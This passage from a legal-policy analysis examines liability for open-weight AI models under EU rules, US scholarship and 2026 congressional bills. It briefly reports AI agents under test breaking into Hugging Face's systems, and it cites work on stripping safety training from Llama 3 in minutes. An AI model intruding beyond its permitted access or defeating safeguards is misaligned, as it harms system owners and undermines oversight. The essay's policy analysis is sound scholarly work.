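Another provision requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each component supplier, covering the information and technical access the provider needs. Free, publicly available components under open-source licences are exempt, unless they are general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this requirement will work when a company downloads a model's weights without contacting the developer. Both provisions belong to the rules on high-risk systems, which now apply from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

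The amendment deals with open release most directly in a new ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Practice Source's *The AI Act has been published in the EU Official Journal* confirms that the Act's prohibitions cover open-source systems. A provider may not put a system on the market if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result "without requiring significant technical modification", unless the system has reasonable safeguards. If people later get round the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures that are reasonable given the system and how the provider released it, and the amendment gives "open-source releases" as an example of a release method.

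The ban thus calls for safeguards before release and allows for the fact that an open developer can do less afterwards. The same approach is the most plausible way to extend the brief's argument to open weights. Much may depend on whether a short round of training that removes the safeguards counts as a significant technical modification.

### Product liability from 9 December 2026

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate the patient. In Europe, compensation is a matter for national law, including the rules each country must adopt under the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. The directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Products placed on the market earlier remain under the 1985 directive it replaces.

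American courts disagree about whether software is a product, but the European Union's directive treats it as one however the supplier delivers it, and treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must show a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also prevents a manufacturer from using a contract term to exclude its liability to the injured person, so a standard disclaimer will not work for the harms and products the directive covers.

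However, the directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. If a company builds a volunteer's open-source software into a commercial product and a defect in that software injures someone, the injured person can claim against the company but not the volunteer.

An activity can be commercial even if the product is supplied free of charge. Supplying software in return for personal data can count as commercial, according to IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service could have trouble claiming the exclusion, while an unpaid researcher would have a good case. A model may not count as open-source software if only its weights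 are published. It is also uncertain whether weights alone are software, which the directive covers, or information, which it does not.

The directive resembles the brief in that a commercial developer cannot simply disclaim liability. But its exclusion depends on whether the activity was commercial, while Khan and her co-authors reasoned mostly from control over data and design. A volunteer could control every training decision and still not be liable under the directive. The directive also covers only some kinds of damage, such as physical injury, recognised psychological harm and loss of data. Discrimination and invasion of privacy, which are prominent in the brief, do not qualify by themselves.

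### Disclosure, fair use and a safe harbour

Khan has also proposed ways to divide responsibility in copyright and platform law, and some of them would protect companies. She co-wrote *AI Art and its Impact on Artists* (Jiang, Brown et al., 2023), a conference paper about image generators that developers trained on pictures and captions from the internet. The paper describes harm to artists' reputations and incomes, as well as plagiarism and copyright infringement. According to the abstract in Khan's curriculum vitae, many students have given up the field.

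The co-authors recommend mandatory disclosure of training data, as well as tools to help artists keep their work out of it. Disclosure can show artists whether there is anyone to sue, though it does not compensate them. Europe now requires a public summary of training content even for open-source models. This partly meets the disclosure recommendation, but a summary may still leave an illustrator unsure whether a developer used her pictures.

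In "Fair Use Considerations for Generative AI Platforms", a solo draft she listed as work in progress in September 2024, Khan asks how American courts should treat such disputes. Users can prompt a model to produce infringing material, but it is hard to predict how much of its output will infringe, so it is unclear how far the platform should be liable. Courts normally decide fair use by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the market. Khan would have them also weigh decisions made during development.

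Khan's summary lists ChatGPT, DALL-E and "LAAMA" (apparently Meta's LLaMA) together as models that have led to lawsuits. Meta published later versions of LLaMA as open weights, while OpenAI runs ChatGPT as a service. Khan does not distinguish between them there, which suggests that her test would apply to both kinds of model.

The judges in the Anthropic case and another 2025 federal case treated pirated copies differently, which shows why such a test could matter. How a company obtains its books is a development decision. The test could help careful developers as well as expose careless ones, and Khan says she wants to identify where fair use is critical and where it may be counterproductive.

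She offers companies more explicit protection in "Platform Safe Harbor for Generative AI", another unfinished solo draft from the same list. She starts from Section 230, the American law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. The safe harbour she proposes for generative AI platforms would build on existing ways of governing online content and deal separately with users' prompts and the resulting AI output.

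Whether Section 230 already protects these platforms is disputed. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) reports that a scholar named Shaheen reads the law as covering them because their output results from users' prompts. Shaheen considers that protection too broad and would make it conditional on measures to prevent harm. Khan's summary also combines protection with responsibilities for platforms, but does not specify the conditions they would have to meet.

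The draft is compatible with the 2023 brief if platforms are protected from liability for what users do and developers remain responsible for data and design. The documents are harder to reconcile when one company is both developer and platform, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. A false medical answer may result from the user's prompt, poor training data or both, and Khan's summary includes no rule for telling these causes apart.

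It is also unclear how the safe harbour would apply to open weights. A developer that only publishes weights sees neither the prompts nor the output, so it does not resemble the platforms Khan describes. A site such as Hugging Face is closer to her idea of a platform because it hosts other people's models, but a stored model is different from the text or images that someone later makes with it.

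## Rival views on liability for open release

Khan has not published a view on whether a developer that gives away its model's weights should be liable for harm on the same terms as one that sells access to its model. Several other American writers have, and they disagree about how much openness should affect liability.

### Equal treatment for open developers

The law professor Bryan Choi (2026), in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, argues that special treatment for open-source AI rests on the same discredited theory as charitable immunity. For generations, many American courts shielded charities from negligence claims, so a patient hurt by careless staff at a charitable hospital often could not recover damages from the hospital. Most states later abolished or narrowed this immunity. Choi argues that people who give something to the public should still take due care, however generous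 or useful the gift. Critics of open-source AI have mostly disputed whether particular models deserve the label, a question Choi considers irrelevant to liability.

Losing an immunity would only put the developer in the same position as other defendants. The patient in the earlier example would still have to prove negligence.

*Tainted Source Code* (Choi, 2025), an earlier article on ordinary open-source software, compares donated code with donated food and blood. Under judge-made law, a donation's charitable nature does not affect liability, but legislatures have added limited safe harbours. Federal law, for instance, protects people who donate food in good faith unless they are grossly negligent or intend harm. A similar rule for model weights could protect a student who makes an ordinary mistake, but not a company that ignores alarming test results. Choi also notes that open-source contributors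 are often hard to sue because they are scattered and anonymous. This is less of a problem with large models, because identifiable organisations usually train them.

David Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, also wants open and closed developers to meet the same standards. Atkinson teaches at the University of Texas at Austin and was previously a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases open models and datasets. He argues that infringing copyright, invading privacy and breaking contracts do not become lawful because a developer publishes the results. He also finds little evidence that open generative AI benefits society more than closed systems do.

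Atkinson would make an exception for genuine scientific research. To qualify, an organisation would have to meet four conditions:

- it is a non-profit;
- its main purpose is scientific research, not product development;
- it releases its work for non-commercial use only, under share-alike licences;
- it gives access only to verified researchers.

Other groups could ask a democratic body for an exemption. A release that raises no legal problem, such as a dataset of public domain books, would not need one.

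These conditions are so strict that an exempt release would not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI. Atkinson's safe harbour would protect controlled sharing among scientists, but the software firm and clinics in the earlier example could not use a model released on those terms.

### The case against broad liability

The Open Technology Institute, part of the think tank New America, gives more weight to what open release makes possible. In *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models*, its researchers Trivedi and Meysenburg (2024) advise policymakers to avoid "broad imposition of liability on developers for downstream harms", as well as broad export controls and licensing requirements. Their main historical example is Linux, the open-source software that Linus Torvalds released in 1991. Torvalds could not have predicted that Android phones, Chromebooks and much of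 the web would one day run on it.

They want regulators to focus on marginal risk, the danger an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models and public information. They also favour laws that require access to training data and disclosure of how developers deal with misuse. They can therefore oppose broad liability and still accept many of the duties of explanation that Khan supports.

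Ben Brooks, whom Trivedi and Meysenburg quote as a Harvard fellow, is more concerned with the most capable models. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), he argues that uncertain liability rules put open developers at a disadvantage. A company with a closed model keeps control of it after release, which helps the company show that it took care, and the industry customs that might guide a court come mostly from closed companies. Many state proposals exempt cheaper or smaller models, but Brooks objects that a developer just above the threshold would suddenly face liability it cannot estimate.

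He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only if they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. But he accepts that the law could require frontier developers to obtain outside evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document their decision. A court could use that record to judge whether a developer took reasonable care. His proposal is therefore more compatible with negligence law than his criticism of liability suggests.

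### Different rules for different components

Nobel and colleagues think that current American law encourages the wrong kind of openness. A developer that publishes powerful weights without safeguards could argue that its licence disclaims liability, that it no longer controls what people do with the model, and that negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. The last defence could defeat a claim by a business that lost money, but not one by the injured patient. A developer that publishes its safety tests or operating records, however, gives future plaintiffs evidence. Publishing weights without safeguards may therefore carry the least legal risk, even though it is the hardest release to reverse.

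They suggest penalising the reckless distribution of dangerous components while protecting developers who disclose what outsiders need for an audit. They also suggest that the rules recognise partly open arrangements, such as letting auditors examine a dataset without making it public. This is a research agenda, and much would depend on how lawmakers define "reckless" and "dangerous".

If courts treat model weights as protected speech, the First Amendment could restrict rules about publishing them. Scholars disagree about this, and Rozenshtein has argued that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights.

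### Khan's place in the debate

Most of these writers start from misuse, innovation or tort doctrine, while Khan starts from the people whose pictures, words and personal details are in the data, and their lack of recourse when someone harms them. Her arguments overlap with theirs, but this does not mean that any of them was replying to her.

Khan's view is closest to those of Choi and Atkinson, who also deny that calling something "open" determines who is responsible. Atkinson also shares her concern that people whose details are in an open dataset have little recourse once others have copied it.

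Khan and Atkinson differ more over access to datasets. In her recent draft, Khan treats it as a public good, which is closer to the view of Trivedi and Meysenburg, while Atkinson's exemption covers only verified researchers. The difference matters less for the library collection Khan recommends, because public domain books would need no exemption. Atkinson would also hold hosting sites responsible for unlawful material if they know, or reasonably should know, about it. Khan wants the duties of dataset hosts clarified, but she also proposes a safe harbour for generative AI platforms.

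Her method is closer to that of Nobel and colleagues. Khan and Hanna examine each stage of making a dataset, much as Nobel and colleagues examine each component of a system. But Khan and Hanna also identify who may be harmed at each stage, whereas Nobel and colleagues weigh components against goals such as safety, innovation and national security, which makes it easy to overlook an injury to one person in a dataset.

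### Who can prevent harm most cheaply

A common argument in law and economics is that liability should fall on whoever could have prevented an injury at the lowest cost, because it gives them a reason to do so. For models with open weights, who that is depends on the harm and on when someone could have acted.

The original developer can do very little after release. Atkinson cites a 2024 paper by Dmitrii Volkov, *Badllama*, on removing the safety training from Meta's Llama 3 in minutes. A developer could therefore argue that the law should not demand safeguards that nobody can make permanent. Atkinson replies that difficulty is no excuse for breaking the law. His example is a Meta model that had memorised a Harry Potter book. He argues that Meta probably distributed the book each time someone downloaded the model.

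This reply is strongest in copyright, provided courts accept that weights can be a copy of a work. It is weaker in negligence, where a court asks what a reasonable developer could have done. The patient's lawyer would do better to challenge the decision to publish, because before publishing, the developer could still have tested the model further, removed dangerous material from the training data and retrained the model, or kept the weights private.

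Brooks sees prevention as a task for many parties. Companies that deploy a model can filter prompts and monitor use, while banks can block suspicious payments and laboratories can control dangerous materials. In the example, the clinics could have a pharmacist check every recommended dose, which would probably cost far less than asking the developer to foresee every medical use of its model.

Nobel and colleagues suggest a "duty to inquire" that would require people who use open components to read the documentation and reports of known faults, and to check more thoroughly for riskier uses. But the clinics could not meet a demanding version of this duty if the developer had not published enough information to check.

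Criminals will not make such inquiries, so hosting sites, which can at least prevent further downloads, may matter more for deliberate misuse. Nobel and colleagues consider making hosts liable when misuse was foreseeable and preventable, but warn that this could discourage companies from providing an essential service. Atkinson would have hosts require documentation for every model and remove material if the uploader fails to correct a licensing problem.

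The dataset curator or original developer is usually in the best position to act on the harms that concern Khan, because the clinics cannot see the training data.

### Harm prevented and useful releases lost

Whether liability is worthwhile depends on how much harm it would prevent and how many useful releases it would stop. The evidence is mainly examples, counts and arguments about incentives.

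Nobel and colleagues cite two real examples of misuse: WormGPT, a tool built on the open model GPT-J for writing malicious software and fraudulent emails, and pro-China influence campaigns that gave fake accounts computer-generated faces. Neither example shows whether open models cause more harm than closed ones. In a 2024 review of the research, Trivedi and Meysenburg found evidence that open models add a concerning risk in the production of child sexual abuse material. They found much less evidence for other harms, and no clear difference between open and closed models in disinformation campaigns.

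Brooks wrote in August 2025 that even the best models offered bad actors "only negligible advantages". That judgement is now out of date. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), Reuters later reported that a customer of another technology company, Modal, had also been compromised. The agents were OpenAI's own, so the incident is not an example of open-weight misuse. But the best open models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so dangerous abilities may not be limited to closed models for long.

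Hugging Face's response to the intrusion is also evidence in favour of open release, because the company used an open-weight model to analyse and contain the attack. A company can run such a model on its own machines, without sending sensitive records to an outside provider or needing its permission. One incident cannot show that a closed model would have done worse, and Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models. Still, rules that reduce open release could take useful tools from defenders as well as attackers. Later that month, Hugging Face joined Nvidia, Microsoft, Mozilla and others in the Open Secure AI Alliance, whose members promised to build and share open tools.

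Adoption figures suggest that stricter liability would affect many people. Brooks reported in 2025 that developers had shared over 38,000 derivatives of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen. These figures show how much developers were experimenting, but not how valuable that work was or how much of it stricter liability would have stopped.

Companies' decisions to hold models back also do not show how much liability affects release. OpenAI approved the release of its open gpt-oss model partly because it was less capable than the company's closed models, and Meta delayed the largest version of Llama. Brooks attributes these choices to commercial interests as well as public concerns about risk.

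Nobel and colleagues cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a federal court in Florida allowed a lawsuit to proceed against a chatbot company over a user's suicide. Because the company ran the chatbot itself, the ruling gives little guidance on what an open developer would owe if a stranger downloaded its weights, altered them and ran the result.

On this evidence, a narrow duty for developers to test for foreseeable dangers and act on serious results is easier to defend than either immunity or liability for every later use of their weights. That duty would add little to what careful companies already do. Liability for every later use could be impossible to insure. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could ruin a small project, which is why Nobel and colleagues worry that a blunt rule would leave the market to the largest companies.

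### Openness and corporate power

Supporters of open release often argue that it prevents a few companies from controlling AI. Brooks fears a "digital feudalism" in which businesses and public agencies have to rent essential technology. If open models prevent this, the benefit may justify some risk.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West dispute the premise in their 2024 *Nature* paper, *Why 'Open' AI Systems Are Actually Closed, and Why This Matters*. West also co-wrote the 2023 brief with Khan. Widder and colleagues accept that openness can make systems more transparent and let people reuse and extend them. But developing a large model also requires data, labour, software tools and enormous computing power, and a few companies control most of these. They conclude that openness alone does not change this concentration of power, and that large companies can use the language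 of openness to strengthen their position.

Advocates of openness concede part of this. Trivedi and Meysenburg quote an earlier version of the paper and agree that open models will exist alongside concentrated markets for hardware and cloud services. Brooks acknowledges that only a few wealthy firms may be able to train frontier models, and that these firms may not always share them.

Nobel and colleagues describe how Apple optimised its devices to run Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. Users could then run the tool on their own phones, which gave them another reason to buy Apple's hardware. Many developers also depend on Nvidia's proprietary software to run models on its chips, even when the model weights are free.

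The counts of derivative models fit both accounts. Hundreds of thousands of adaptations suggest that open weights give many people some control over how they use AI. But most of those adaptations derive from models by Meta and Alibaba, two of the world's largest technology companies. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have increased competition among leading developers, but they have not made it feasible for volunteers to train large models.

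This evidence weakens the argument that Meta should be exempt because its releases make AI more democratic. But it does not justify placing the same burden on a university lab, which lacks Meta's market power and legal budget.

### Bills before Congress

No US federal statute settles these questions, but members of Congress have made several proposals in 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most developed. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The comparison does not discuss open weights, so the last column below is an inference from the main requirements.

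| Proposal | Main requirement | Likely effect on an open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government testing and safety standards, with liability for some unintended actions by models | Could prevent publication; responsibility for altered copies is uncertain |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before releasing an advanced model | Would apply while the developer still controls the weights |
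| Revised FRONTIER Act | Evaluation by independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | Could allow open release after outside evaluation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ability to slow, suspend or shut down the most powerful systems | Impossible to satisfy for copies on other people's machines |

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on liability. Its sponsors, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service dates the announcement of the draft text to 2 December. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would impose civil penalties for violations and let states adopt stronger protections.

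Hashim and colleagues report that developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule seems best suited to cases where an AI agent breaks into another company's computers without being told to. It would less clearly help the patient, who followed bad advice from a model that a software firm had altered. It may also not cover deliberate misuse, where the model does what its user intends.

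The draft would almost immediately allow the Commerce Secretary to issue emergency orders halting dangerous models, although most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Such an order could stop a developer from publishing weights or a host from distributing them, but it would come too late for copies already downloaded. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. If it covers open-weight models above its threshold, it would in effect prohibit their publication. Nobel and colleagues make a similar criticism of California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024.

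A threshold based on revenue could spare smaller developers. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft called the Great American AI Act, whose main duties applied to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to a report on ArcaMax, a syndication site. That threshold would protect students and most university labs but not Meta, though it may have changed in the revised bill. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and protecting their weights from theft. Once a company has released its weights, a plan to protect them from theft has little purpose, but its plan for managing catastrophic risks could help show whether it took reasonable care before the release.

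Other members of Congress have addressed compensation more directly. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies but override state AI laws. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports on a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier for injured people to sue developers. Either proposal's effect on open-weight models would depend heavily on whether the duty ends at release or extends to foreseeable changes that others make to the model.
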